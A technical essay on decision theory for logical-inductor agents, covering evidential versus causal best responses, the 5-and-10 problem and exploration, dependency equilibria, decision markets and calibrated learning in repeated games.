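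Keeping the division by m gives a stronger result, a gain of at least (best − next) × d/2m. In a row with two outcomes, worth 1 and 0, this equals the upper limit for coherent prices. So if an action is unlikely and its payoff depends on the other player, some tiny change in prices will always have a large effect on its value. The exception is an action with the same payoff in every column, such as walking to work in the tram example, which is worth 1 at any prices.

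The later proofs about repeated play use this lemma to help show that if an action is never a best response in some region of prices, it does worse than the best response by a definite margin at prices well inside that region.

### Measuring changes by ratios

People who build belief networks have the same problem. A belief network represents a joint distribution with tables of conditional probabilities, and an expert often has to estimate the entries. In *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, Chan and Darwiche (2011) asked how much an error in one entry can affect the network's answers.

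One of their networks estimates the probability that someone has tampered with a fire alarm. The estimate is 50 per cent when there is a report of people leaving the building but no smoke. Raising the prior probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036 increases the estimate to 65 per cent, as does lowering the probability of a false report from 0.01 to 0.0047. They found that an estimate is least robust when it is near 50 per cent and the probability being changed is near 0 or 1.

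In the most extreme example, X and Y are independent, X has a small probability ε, and Y has probability 1 − ε. You then learn that X and Y are either both true or both false. These two possibilities started out equally likely, each with probability ε(1 − ε), so Y now has probability one half. If X's probability had been zero instead of ε, both would have to be false, and Y's probability would be zero. The difference between these two answers is one half however small ε is, because X and Y were unlikely to match, just as an action with a small row mass is unlikely.

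They solved this by measuring changes in odds, which are the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite. If the odds of an entry for a yes-or-no variable change by some factor, no answer's odds can change by more than that factor. In the tampering example, the prior's odds and the answer's odds both rise by a factor of about 1.86.

Chan and Darwiche (2012), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, used a measure of distance that extends this idea to whole distributions. To calculate it, divide each outcome's old probability by its new one, then take the logarithm of the largest ratio minus the logarithm of the smallest:

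D = ln(largest ratio) − ln(smallest ratio)

The odds of any conditional probability can then change by a factor of at most e^D, however unlikely the condition is.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, moving r from 0.76 to 0.75 lowers the odds of cooperation from 3.17 to 3, which requires a D of at least 0.054. All three movements in the table at the start of this section make this change with exactly this minimum D, but their L1 distances range from 0.01 down to 0.0002. So a conditional forecast is robust if every price is accurate in proportion to its size.

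A market may not have that kind of accuracy. The logical inductor guarantees described earlier limit absolute gaps, such as the difference between the sum of the prices and 1. An error of 0.0001 hardly matters for a share priced at 0.38, but it is half the price of a share at 0.0002. D is also infinite if a price changes from zero to any positive number, so it can't measure small steps towards or away from certainty.

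### Two sets of beliefs that agree

Averaging two sets of beliefs can change the best action even if both sets agree on it. *Two Notions of Best Response* shows this with a story about a wizard. On even-numbered turns, the wizard puts a curse on the player with probability 0.8, and on odd-numbered turns with probability 0.5. The player can eat a toad to weaken the curse but would rather not. These utilities are reconstructed to reproduce the published results:

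| | Cursed | Not cursed |
|---|---|---|
| **Eats the toad** | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| **Doesn't eat it** | 0 | 1 |

On an even turn, eating is worth 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26 and not eating is worth 0.2. The player therefore nearly always eats the toad. On an odd turn, both actions are worth 0.5, and the player eats it half the time. If the player fails to eat on 1 per cent of even turns, the prices are:

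| | Eats, cursed | Eats, not cursed | Doesn't eat, cursed | Doesn't eat, not cursed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Even turn** | 0.792 | 0.198 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| **Odd turn** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Half-and-half mixture** | 0.521 | 0.224 | 0.129 | 0.126 |

Eating is a best response at the even-turn prices and ties for best at the odd-turn prices. But in the mixture, eating is worth 0.34 and not eating is worth 0.49. (The value of not eating approaches the published 0.5 as failures to eat on even turns become rarer.) The best-response region for eating therefore isn't convex, because it contains both price points but not their midpoint.

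The reversal happens because not eating is evidence about the turn. About 98 per cent of the probability in the not-eating row comes from odd turns, when the wizard is less dangerous, compared with 34 per cent in the eating row. A player therefore assigns a curse probability 0.51 if they don't eat and 0.70 if they do, even though eating doesn't affect the wizard.

The causal rule does not use this evidence. The overall probability of a curse in the mixture is 0.65, so eating is worth 0.38 and not eating is worth 0.35. Eating must remain the causal best response here because causal best-response regions are convex.

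This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which one option does better in every group but worse when the groups are combined. It can happen without the tie on odd turns. If the probability of a curse on those turns is 0.51, eating is strictly better on both kinds of turn but still worse when the two are combined.

An evidential player who has kept count of the turns avoids the reversal and has no reason to use the mixture, just as a player who knows whether they have the craving does in the smoking lesion problem. The reversal affects a player who has lost count, or one whose prices average over both kinds of turn.

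Mixing about 0.5 per cent of the odd-turn prices into the even-turn prices is enough to make not eating better. The addition supplies a fifth of the probability in the not-eating row, because the even-turn prices give that row so little probability. The probability of escaping the curse, given that the player doesn't eat, rises from 0.20 to 0.26, while the value of eating hardly changes. If the player failed to eat on only 0.1 per cent of even turns, mixing in 0.05 per cent would be enough.

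This example depends on the difference in row masses. If the player ate the toad half the time on both kinds of turn, the probability of a curse in the mixture would be 0.65 in each row, and eating would still be better. In general, when two price points have the same row masses, the condition

u(a) · p(a)/m(a) ≥ u(b) · p(b)/m(b)

divides by the same two numbers at every mixture of them. It is then a linear condition on the prices, so the argument that proves convexity for the causal rule works for the evidential rule too.

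The mixture also loses subjective independence. The two rows are proportional at the even-turn prices and at the odd-turn prices, but not in the mixture. Mixing two subjectively independent matrices preserves independence only if they have the same forecast of everyone else or the same probabilities for the agent's own actions.

The evidential region is compact, though not convex. Compact here means that the region includes the limit of any sequence of price points inside it. Suppose r is 0.8 and defecting is worth 1.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and let the probability of cooperating shrink from 0.1 to 0.01, 0.001 and so on. Cooperating is best at every step. In the limit, the probability is zero and the row for cooperating is empty, but the rule of upper and lower values assigns cooperating an upper value of 2, so it still qualifies. A stricter rule that gave every untaken action its worst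 payoff would exclude this limit, and the region would be missing part of its boundary.

### The shape of the boundary

The boundary between two actions is the set of price points at which they tie. Multiplying out the two row masses turns the tie into

[u(a) · p(a)] × m(b) = [u(b) · p(b)] × m(a)

Every term contains one price from row a multiplied by one price from row b. The evidential boundary is therefore a quadratic surface, which can curve. On the causal rule, the actions tie when

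Σ (u(a, c) − u(b, c)) × (total of column c) = 0

This equation does not multiply any price by another, so the causal boundary is flat. In Hi-Lo, for example, the boundary is the plane on which the probability that the other player chooses High is 1/3. Spohn gave up hope of a simple method for finding dependency equilibria when he encountered these quadratic equations, writing that "all linear ease is lost".

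For the Prisoner's Dilemma, let CD be the price of the outcome in which the agent cooperates and the other player defects, and name the other three prices in the same way. The agent's two actions tie when

2CC × (DC + DD) = (3DC + DD) × (CC + CD)

which simplifies to

CC × DD = CC × DC + 3 × CD × DC + CD × DD

With four outcomes, the coherent price points fill a tetrahedron. Each corner represents certainty about one outcome. Along one edge the agent is sure to cooperate, and along the opposite edge it is sure to defect.

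The boundary is curved, but it consists entirely of straight lines. For any value v between 1 and 2, cooperating is worth v if the other player cooperates with probability v/2 in the cooperation row, and defecting is worth v if that probability is (v − 1)/2 in the defection row. If these two forecasts stay fixed and only the probability that the agent cooperates varies, the price point moves along a straight line from one edge to the other, and the actions remain tied. As v rises from 1 to 2, the ends of the line slide along their edges, and the line sweeps out a twisted strip.

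This picture shows why unlikely actions are so sensitive to small price changes. Near the edge where the agent is sure to defect, price points with very different forecasts in the cooperation row lie close together. A small change in prices can therefore cross the strip there, even if the same change in forecast would take a large change in prices in the middle of the tetrahedron.

The boundary's quadratic shape also explains the toad example, because a straight line can cross a flat surface only once but can meet a quadratic surface twice. The line from the even-turn prices to the odd-turn prices meets the boundary 0.5 per cent of the way along and again at the odd-turn prices, where the two actions tie. Between those points, not eating is better.

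### Where every player is indifferent

Each player has their own boundaries. In a dependency equilibrium where every action has positive probability, all of a player's actions are worth the same, so the price point lies on every player's boundaries. *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (Portakal and Sturmfels, 2022) named the set of points that satisfy all the quadratic equations for these boundaries the Spohn variety. In algebraic geometry, a variety is the set of solutions to some polynomial equations. The Spohn variety includes solutions with negative or complex numbers, so only the part made up of probabilities can represent beliefs.

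If two players have two actions each, the variety is where two quadratic surfaces meet, and usually consists of a single smooth curve. The Prisoner's Dilemma is an exception. The other player's equation is the same as the agent's with CD and DC exchanged:

CC × DD = CC × CD + 3 × CD × DC + DC × DD

Subtracting this from the agent's equation leaves

(DC − CD) × (CC − DD) = 0

So either CD equals DC or CC equals DD. Each condition defines a plane, and the variety consists of two curves, one in each plane.

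The curve with CD = DC is the symmetric family of equilibria described earlier. It runs through the tetrahedron from the mutual defection corner to the mutual cooperation corner.

The curve with CC = DD contains the asymmetric family, in which one player is likelier to cooperate than the other. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* gives a formula for it, in terms of a number t between −1/3 and 1/3:

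| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3(1 − t²)/8 | (1 − t)(1 − 3t)/8 |
| **Agent defects** | (1 + t)(1 + 3t)/8 | 3(1 − t²)/8 |

The agent cooperates with probability (1 − t)/2. At t = 1/3, the price CD reaches zero and the other three prices are each 1/3. At t = −1/3, DC reaches zero instead. At t = 0, the curve crosses the symmetric family at the point where each player cooperates half the time.

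The asymmetric curve continues outside the tetrahedron. As t goes from −1/3 to −1, the price DC becomes negative and then returns to zero at the corner where the agent is certain to cooperate and the other player is certain to defect. Portakal and Windisch drew this curve for a Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly different payoffs, where it also reaches both corners at which one player cooperates and the other defects from outside the tetrahedron. Because the curve approaches these corners from outside, those outcomes count as equilibria only under their looser definition, which allows negative numbers.

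The two curves meet only because the game is symmetric. Suppose the other player's payoff for defecting against a cooperator rises from 3 to 3.1. The same subtraction now gives

(DC − CD) × (CC − DD) = 0.1 × CD × (CC + DC)

If all four prices are positive, so is the right-hand side. Then either DC is greater than CD and CC is greater than DD, or both inequalities are reversed. No path of equilibria can pass from one case to the other, so the crossing splits into two pieces, one leading to mutual cooperation and the other to mutual defection. This agrees with Portakal and Sturmfels, who classified typical games with two actions per player and found that in games like this one each piece joins a corner of the tetrahedron to a point on one of its faces. A tiny change in payoffs can therefore remove the continuous path of equilibria from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

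Correlated equilibria have a simpler geometry because they use the causal rule. In one version of Bach or Stravinsky, each player gets 3 for meeting at their favourite concert, 2 for meeting at the other one and 0 for being alone. According to *The GameTheory package for Macaulay2*, the correlated equilibria of this game form a convex solid with five corners and six flat faces. The Spohn variety consists of two straight lines and a curve, and only one of the lines passes through the inside of the tetrahedron. At one end of the segment inside the tetrahedron, the players go to Bach together with probability 0.4, to Stravinsky together with probability 0.4, and each to their own favourite with probability 0.2. Each player then expects 2, whichever concert they choose. At the other end, they always go to different concerts and get 0.

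In a dependency equilibrium with only positive probabilities, each player is on the boundary where their actions tie, so the slightest change in prices can break the tie. At the crossing point in the Prisoner's Dilemma, moving 0.001 from mutual cooperation to CD lowers the value of cooperating from 1.5 to 1.496. An agent that always takes the action with the higher value would then defect for certain, although the prices implied an even chance that it would cooperate. Nash equilibria in which players randomise have the same weakness under the causal rule, since a player randomises only between actions that tie.

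## Whether prices for untaken actions can be trusted

Traders have a reason to correct wrong prices for the action the agent takes, because the outcome settles every bet on it. But bets on what would follow from the other actions are conditional contracts, which lapse if the agent does something else. So the forecast for an action the agent never takes can stay wrong forever, even if the action's price is above zero and its conditional expected utility is well defined.

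### The 5-and-10 problem

Garrabrant showed this with an agent that chooses between 5 and 10 every day, with no other players. Taking 5 gives it a utility of 0.5, and taking 10 gives it a utility of 1. The agent takes 5 if a logical inductor gives 5 the higher conditional expected utility, and 10 otherwise. Garrabrant described a logical inductor with which the agent keeps taking 5 rather than learning to take 10.

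Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. Each day then goes like this:

1. The trader sells contracts that pay the agent's utility in dollars if it takes 10, and asks only 1 cent for each. They would pay a dollar if the agent took 10, so better-informed traders buy them, but those traders run out of money before the price rises much.
2. The trader also holds the price of the matching contract for 5 at 50 cents, which is accurate.
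3. The agent compares 0.01 with 0.5 and takes 5.
4. The contracts on 5 pay 50 cents, so nobody gains or loses. The contracts on 10 lapse, and the buyers get their money back.

Everyone starts the next day with the same money as before. The better-informed traders were right about 10 but earned nothing from it, so they have no more influence on the price.

These prices still meet the definition of a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited profit from bets that always lapse. They are also calibrated. The prices of "the agent takes 10 and its utility is 1" and "the agent takes 10" both fall towards zero, as they should, because both sentences are false every day. Only the ratio of the two prices is wrong, and calibration doesn't constrain that ratio when both prices approach zero.

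Garrabrant assumed that news of each day's action and utility reaches the market before the next day's trading. If the news takes longer, the same method works on a sequence of days spaced further apart.

The construction shows that this can happen with some logical inductor, but it may not happen with a typical one. Sam Eisenstat defended this kind of worst-case analysis in the comments on Garrabrant's post, arguing that it is hard to work out exactly how an inductor's traders will behave.

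### What proofs can fix

Eisenstat also pointed out that a modified inductor gets this example right. Its prices must respect the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and anything already proved must have a price of 1. There is a short proof that if the agent takes 10, its utility is 1, so the price of "the agent takes 10 and its utility is below 1" must be zero. As long as "the agent takes 10" has a positive price, the conditional expected utility of 10 is exactly 1, and traders can't change it however much money they have.

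This depends on the proof being available. Eisenstat called the example an illustration because the theory is meant for decisions in which the agent doesn't have time to prove what follows from each action and must generalise from experience instead. An agent often can't prove in time whether another program will cooperate. If neither answer has a proof yet, the modified inductor's rules allow any forecast, and a wealthy trader can again choose the forecast.

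Another commenter suggested funding traders to keep the price of every action above some minimum. Eisenstat replied that this wouldn't help, because the contracts on an untaken action would still lapse, however high that action's price was. The wealthy trader loses money only if the agent actually takes 10 sometimes. The "grain of uncertainty" that Meulemans and colleagues require has the same limitation, because it makes forecasts possible without testing them.

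### Exploring at a fixed rate

Exploration does test them. In the version Garrabrant considered, the agent uses a small threshold ε:

- If the price of "the agent takes 5" is below ε, take 5.
- If the price of "the agent takes 10" is below ε, take 10.
- Otherwise, take the action with the higher conditional expected utility.

The agent doesn't need a source of randomness for this. If ε is 0.01 and the price of "the agent takes 10" stayed below 1 cent, the agent would take 10 every day, and anyone who had bought the share for less than a cent would receive a dollar. A logical inductor's prices can't allow such an easy profit forever. The price therefore settles near 1 cent, and the agent takes 10 on roughly one day in a hundred, with no pattern that an efficient trader can exploit.

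The wealthy trader's losses on those days eventually use up its money. If it sells 1,000 contracts a day at 1 cent each, it loses $990 whenever the agent explores and gains nothing on the other days, so it loses an average of $9.90 a day. After it runs out, better-informed traders push the value of 10 up to 1, and the agent takes 10 except when it explores. The agent's average utility is then about 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995.

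The missing 0.005 is a small loss here. But an agent that makes many decisions and takes a bad action in one per cent of them may do serious damage, as Garrabrant noted.

### Exploring less and less

The obvious remedy is to let the exploration rate fall to zero. *Density zero exploration*, a post that credits the idea to Garrabrant, works out how fast the rate can fall. It has to fall slowly enough that the agent still explores infinitely often, because otherwise a rich enough trader could still have money left after the last test.

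An exploration probability of 1/2ⁿ on day n falls too fast. These probabilities add up to 1, so the agent explores only once on average in its whole life. A probability of 1/n can also fail, even though 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, because a trader can choose to interfere only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The chances of exploration on those days are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which again add up to 1. If the decisions on those days are the important ones, the agent may get nearly all of them wrong.

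The solution is to explore enough on every set of days that an efficient program can pick out. The agent gives each such set X a positive weight p(X), with the weights adding up to 1. On the kth day in X, the set contributes p(X)/k to the probability of exploring. The total probability for a day is the sum of the contributions from all the sets that contain it.

For example, suppose the set of all days has a weight of 1/2 and the powers of two have a weight of 1/4. The set of all days adds about 0.0005 to the probability of exploring on day 1,023, and about the same on day 1,024. Day 1,024 also gets 0.25/10 = 0.025 because it is the tenth power of two. These extra contributions add up to a quarter of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so a trader that interferes on the powers of two eventually runs out of money. The total probability of exploring on a given day still tends to zero.

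One argument that the agent explores as often as these probabilities suggest is that, if it stopped exploring on some set of days, a trader could make unlimited profit by selling shares in "the agent explores today" on those days. But *a difficulty with density zero exploration* points out that this argument can fail if the market learns very late whether the agent explored. The trader's possible debts then pile up while it waits, and if it limits them by trading less often, its total profit may be finite. The post's author later decided that this isn't a serious problem as long as an efficient program can calculate a limit on the delay. It is then possible to choose days far enough apart that the market learns what happened on one before the next, and the agent still explores infinitely often on those days.

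A falling rate also makes the forecasts harder to get right, because small errors matter more when the row mass is small. *Musings on Exploration* cites a theorem on efficient estimators to the same effect.

### Actions that nobody should try

An agent that explores infinitely often will eventually take every action, however low its rate of exploration. If an action would permanently destroy everything of value, testing it even once is unacceptable. *Musings on Exploration* gives the examples of launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downwards when close to the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random bits.

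Its author would prefer an agent that explores only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by exploring, and doesn't expect a disaster. The usual setting for logical inductor agents doesn't allow this calculation, because it scores each round separately and so can't represent lasting losses. Planning ahead doesn't fully solve the original problem either. An agent that starts out almost certain that any departure from its routine leads to hell will never depart from it, and so will never find out that it was wrong.

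One reader replied that similar but simpler agents carry out most of the useful tests. An agent with a very large brain could simulate one with a slightly smaller brain facing the same choice and learn from what happened to it. The author answered that the standard rule still makes the agent explore infinitely often, no matter what it has learned from others.

*Musings on Exploration* also discusses a puzzle called Troll Bridge, in which a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as an exploration step. Crossing safely is worth 1, staying put is worth 0.5, and being on the bridge when it blows up is worth 0. An agent that has crossed only while exploring will value crossing at 0, so it won't choose to cross, although it would be safe if it did. The author considers the puzzle unfair, because a troll could target almost any method of learning by experiment. Even so, the puzzle clearly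 shows that testing an action can accurately measure its value as an exploration step without measuring its value as a deliberate choice.

### When exploring breaks the correlation

The same thing can happen without a troll. An agent may take an action because it has the highest expected utility or because the exploration rule requires it, and other players may be able to predict only the first kind of choice. Their behaviour may then be uncorrelated with the agent's in the rounds that test the alternative.

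Garrabrant's example is a variant of the 5-and-10 problem in which the agent's utility is

U = (number taken + 100 × price of "the agent takes 5") / 1,000

So the agent gets a little more for taking 10, but much more if the market expects it to take 5. With exploration at a rate of 1 per cent, the utilities are:

| | Price of "takes 5" | Utility of taking 5 | Utility of taking 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
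| **Agent usually takes 5** | 0.99 | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| **Agent usually takes 10** | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.011 |

Suppose the agent usually takes 5, which yields 0.104. When it explores, it takes 10 on a day when the market still expects 5, and it gets 0.109. The conditional value of 10 rises to 0.109, so the agent starts choosing 10. Once the market comes to expect 10, the agent's utility falls to 0.011, about a tenth of what it got at the start. The agent doesn't switch back, because exploring 5 now yields only 0.006.

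Every price in this story is accurate. Taking 10 adds 0.005 on any given day, and a causal theorist would say that the agent chooses correctly throughout. Part of the explanation is that the agent can read the price before it acts, so it learns nothing more about that part of its utility from its action. The price plays the same role as the craving in the smoking lesion problem.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent may not be able to read the other player's move in advance, but exploration has the same effect. Suppose the other player tries to copy the agent and predicts it about as well as the agent predicts itself. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, both players get 2 as long as they cooperate. On the rare occasions when the agent explores by defecting, the imitator fails to predict it and cooperates, so the agent gets 3. The agent learns to expect 3 from defecting and begins to defect. The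 imitator follows, and both get 1. Exploring by cooperating now yields 0, so both keep defecting.

These are the price matrices before and after the change, with exploration again at 1 per cent:

| | Both cooperate | Agent cooperates, other defects | Agent defects, other cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| **After** | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 |

In each matrix the two rows are proportional, so defecting is best under both the evidential rule and the causal one. But in an equal mixture of the two matrices, the other player cooperates 99 per cent of the time if the agent does and 1 per cent of the time if it doesn't, which makes cooperating worth 1.98 and defecting 1.02. The players' choices are strongly correlated over the whole history, but an agent that knows which phase it is in can't use that correlation.

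Exploration therefore cuts the action off from its usual causes, like an intervention in a causal model, unless the opponent can foresee when the agent will explore. An evidential agent that never defects never tests the belief that keeps it cooperating. If it explores to test that belief, it measures what happens when it defects unpredictably, but the belief is about what happens when it defects for its usual reasons.

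### Exploring predictably

*Predictable Exploration* suggests that the agent should explore in a way that other players can foresee, so that it learns what happens when it reliably takes an action. But if the agent's own market can also foresee the exploration, the probability of every other action falls to zero, and the forecasts conditional on those actions are again unreliable. And in the Prisoner's Dilemma, other players may defect against an agent they expect to cooperate.

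The agent could deal with the second problem by exploring policies instead of single actions. One such policy, NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly above its estimate of the other player's probability of cooperating. This gives the other player a reason to cooperate, and two NicerBots push each other's probabilities up until both cooperate. But agents that combine a logical inductor with either the evidential or the causal rule defect against NicerBot, and a shrewd opponent might hold out for a more generous policy.

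For the first problem, the post proposes choosing the policy with an early version of the market, which has had less time to compute, and using a later version to supply the policy's beliefs. The early market can't predict the exploration, but players who have run for longer can. The early market has to be good enough to choose a sensible policy, and the author doesn't know how to specify when it is. The author presents the approach as an idea that hasn't got very far.

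### Disagreement about a correlation

If untested forecasts are unreliable, two reasoners may also disagree about them with no obvious way to settle the matter. Suppose Ann and Bob want a distant agent to do them a favour worth 4. They can do something that costs them 1 and has no effect on the agent, but may be evidence about what it will do. Their forecasts of the favour are:

| | If they pay the cost | If they don't | Expected gain from paying |
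|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 × 4 − 1 = 1.4 |
| **Bob** | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.05 × 4 − 1 = −0.8 |

Ann wants to pay and Bob doesn't. If they pay and the favour arrives, that is some evidence for Ann's forecast of 0.9 over Bob's 0.6. But Bob can accept her 0.9 and say that the favour would have been almost as likely if they hadn't paid. The decision depends on the difference between the probability of the favour if they pay and its probability if they don't, and they can observe the outcome of only one action. If both forecasts concern the output of a fixed computation, there may be no fact about what it would have output had they acted differently.

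It makes more sense for them to compare the methods behind their forecasts than to split the difference, which ignores how each of them arrived at their numbers. Before they decide, neither knows which column will come true, so each uses the same general methods for both columns. They can test these methods on other mathematical questions whose answers become known, and give more weight to the methods that predict well. If their beliefs come from logical inductors, they could collect the successful traders from both markets, or run one market with all the traders from the start. The combined market is more thorough because it also tests the traders against each other, but it needs much more computation.

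This assumes that a method that works on questions with known answers will also work on this one. The wealthy trader in the 5-and-10 problem shows how that assumption can fail. Its bets on 5 are always accurate and its bets on 10 always lapse, so it would enter the combined market with a perfect record. More thinking is also risky, because Ann and Bob might work out what the distant agent will do. Their own action would then be no evidence about what it does, and they would have no reason to pay.

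### Testing promises instead of pricing actions

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, gave up on pricing untaken actions altogether. In their theory, a hypothesis is a program that recommends an action each round and promises a reward for following it. The agent also estimates its own reward each round. To count as boundedly rational, it has to meet two conditions:

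- Its estimates must not be above its actual rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must test it by taking the recommended actions, and the rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

In the 5-and-10 problem, one hypothesis is "take 10 and get 1". An agent that always takes 5 and estimates 0.5 has to test this hypothesis. Each test yields exactly 1, so the shortfall never grows, and the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis. The agent's estimate must therefore rise to 1. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must also earn an average of 1 in the long run, which requires taking 10 in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

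Oesterheld and colleagues built such agents by holding an auction every round. The hypothesis that promises the most wins, pays that amount and receives the reward. No hypothesis can bid more than it owns, but each gets a small allowance. The total allowance per round approaches zero, while each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, much like the exploration probabilities above.

The wealthy trader's trick fails here because a hypothesis can't bet against an action. It can only recommend a different action and promise more for it. Suppose one hypothesis bids 0.99 for taking 10. A rich hypothesis that recommends taking 5 has to bid more than 0.99 each round and gets back only 0.5, so a fortune of 1,000 lasts about 2,000 rounds.

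The theory guarantees that if an efficient program can identify an option that always pays at least a certain amount when the agent takes it, the agent learns to earn at least that much on average. It also guarantees that if the agent cannot predict an option's payoffs, the agent learns to earn at least their average. Two such agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other can learn to cooperate, although the theory also allows many other outcomes.

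The first guarantee leads the agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem if the closed box is full every time the agent takes only that box. This condition fails if the predictor can't foresee the agent's tests, because the box is then empty when the agent makes a rare test of taking one box. The guarantee is also weak in Garrabrant's variant. Taking 10 always pays at least 0.01, so the theory guarantees only 0.01, even though the agent could earn 0.104 if the market expected it to take 5.

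These guarantees hold only in the long run, and the agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests. It also considers only the current round's reward. If a hypothesis keeps predicting high rewards for a disastrous action, the agent has to try that action, so the problem of irreversible actions remains. Oesterheld and colleagues chose not to require random exploration, partly because methods that use it usually aim to minimise regret, which can mean earning less. They suspect that agents like theirs could be built from a logical inductor with built-in pseudorandom exploration.

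### Decision markets

Economists and computer scientists ran into the same problem when they tried to use markets to make decisions for people. In 1999, Robin Hanson proposed running one conditional market for each action, taking the action with the best forecast, and cancelling the other markets. An expert trading in these markets can have a motive to distort prices, unlike the wealthy trader in the 5-and-10 problem, who had none.

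Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, gave an example. A company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever the market considers more likely to make a profit. An expert who trades last sees these figures:

| | Market's forecast of a profit | Expert's belief |
|---|---|---|
| **Solar** | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **Wind** | 2/5 | 2/5 |

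The market pays the expert for improving the forecast of the chosen action. If she is honest, the company chooses wind, whose forecast she cannot improve, and she earns nothing. If she corrects the solar forecast but claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company chooses solar, and she earns 2/9 on average under the scoring rule in the example. Her lie about wind costs her nothing because the company cancels that market.

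Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that no scoring rule can prevent this if the company always picks the action that looks best. Chen, Kash and colleagues extended the result in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, showing that honest forecasts are each expert's uniquely best choice only if every action has some chance of being taken, whatever the market's final forecasts are. To see why, suppose the company will certainly not choose wind, and two experts disagree only about wind. Any given report earns them the same amount on average, so they have the same best report, which can't be honest for both.

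If every action has some chance of being taken, the market can restore the incentive to forecast honestly by dividing each payment by the probability of the action taken. Suppose the company invests in wind only 1 per cent of the time. When it does, it pays 100 times as much for wind forecasts, so on average the expert earns as much from them as if the company always chose wind. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. If the assistant picks the question at random and gives more weight to questions that were less likely to be picked, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

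A logical inductor can do without these larger payments because it has infinitely many rounds in which to bankrupt a bad trader. A company making a single decision has only one round. It can make the chance of a poor choice as small as it likes, but the most it might have to pay grows without limit as that chance shrinks. It also has to convince the experts that it would go through with a poor choice. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), the experts needn't know the exact probabilities as long as they trust that every action has a chance of being chosen. Experts may find even that hard to believe, since managers deciding between two developers don't want to hire the slower one at random.

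The company can avoid the lottery if it needs only the right action and not the forecasts. Chen and colleagues showed that a company that maximises expected value can pay a single expert to recommend the best action. A share of the resulting profit is enough, because the expert then earns most by recommending the action the company would want.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) keeps the forecasts but makes two or more experts compete, so that one's gain is another's loss. The company uses the most favourable forecast for each action and then picks the best action. An expert who exaggerates solar's prospects may get it chosen, but an honest rival with the same information will then score better. Understating wind's prospects achieves nothing if the rival forecasts them honestly. The company therefore chooses the best action without randomizing. However, forecasts for the actions not taken don't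 affect anyone's score, so the experts have no positive reason to make them accurate.

Other designs change what the experts know or what they forecast. In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), the experts report at the same time, so none of them can be sure which decision will follow, and that uncertainty can replace the lottery. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023), they forecast a substitute quantity, which helps only if there is one that predicts the outcome well. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats such designs as interchangeable ways of scoring advice against something the advice can't change, and restates the original limit for cases where no such thing is available.

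Even honest forecasts may leave out something important about an untaken action. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) describes someone deciding whether to install a software update. If she asks for the probability of "failure" without separating minor failures from major ones, she may keep the old software even though the update is the better choice. Since she never installs the update, she can't find out that she asked the wrong question.

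## What agents learn to play when they respond to prices repeatedly

In a repeated game, bets on the action an agent takes pay out every round, so forecasts for that action become accurate. This limits which patterns of play can last. Foster and Vohra (1997) proved in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* that if ordinary players all make calibrated forecasts of each other's play and best-respond to those forecasts each round, the long-run frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* adapts their proof to logical inductors, but needs an extra assumption to complete it.

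### Best responses to calibrated forecasts

Foster and Vohra's players follow the causal rule. The proof has four steps:

1. Record the share of rounds so far in which each joint outcome occurred. Shares lie between 0 and 1, so they converge along some sequence of ever later rounds. It is enough to show that every such limit is a correlated equilibrium.
2. Pick an action that the player takes in a positive share of rounds, and sort those rounds by the forecast she held. Since she best-responds, every one of these forecasts lies in the action's best-response region.
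3. Her forecasts are calibrated, so the opponent's frequencies over all the rounds in which she takes the action are a weighted average of these forecasts.
4. The best-response region is convex under the causal rule, so it contains the average. The action is therefore a best response to what the opponent does, on average, when she takes it, as correlated equilibrium requires.

In Hi-Lo, for example, High is a best response if the other player chooses High with probability at least 1/3. Suppose a player forecasts this probability as 0.4 in 600 rounds and 0.7 in 300 rounds. She chooses High in all 900 rounds, and the other player chooses High in about 240 + 210 = 450 of them. The average, 0.5, is at least 1/3 because both forecasts are.

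Step 3 also requires the player to break ties the same way every time. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they don't. Suppose both always forecast 50 per cent, which makes their actions equally good, and both show heads in even rounds and tails in odd ones. The forecasts are calibrated, but the coins match every time, so the player who wants a mismatch would gain by showing the opposite side each time.

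Best-responding to an opponent's past play isn't enough without calibration. In fictitious play, a learning rule George Brown proposed in 1951, a player assumes her opponent will choose each action as often as he has so far. Lloyd Shapley found a game in which this fails. Each player picks a number from one to three. The first player gets 1 if the numbers match. The second gets 1 if his number comes straight after hers, counting one as the number after three. All other payoffs are zero.

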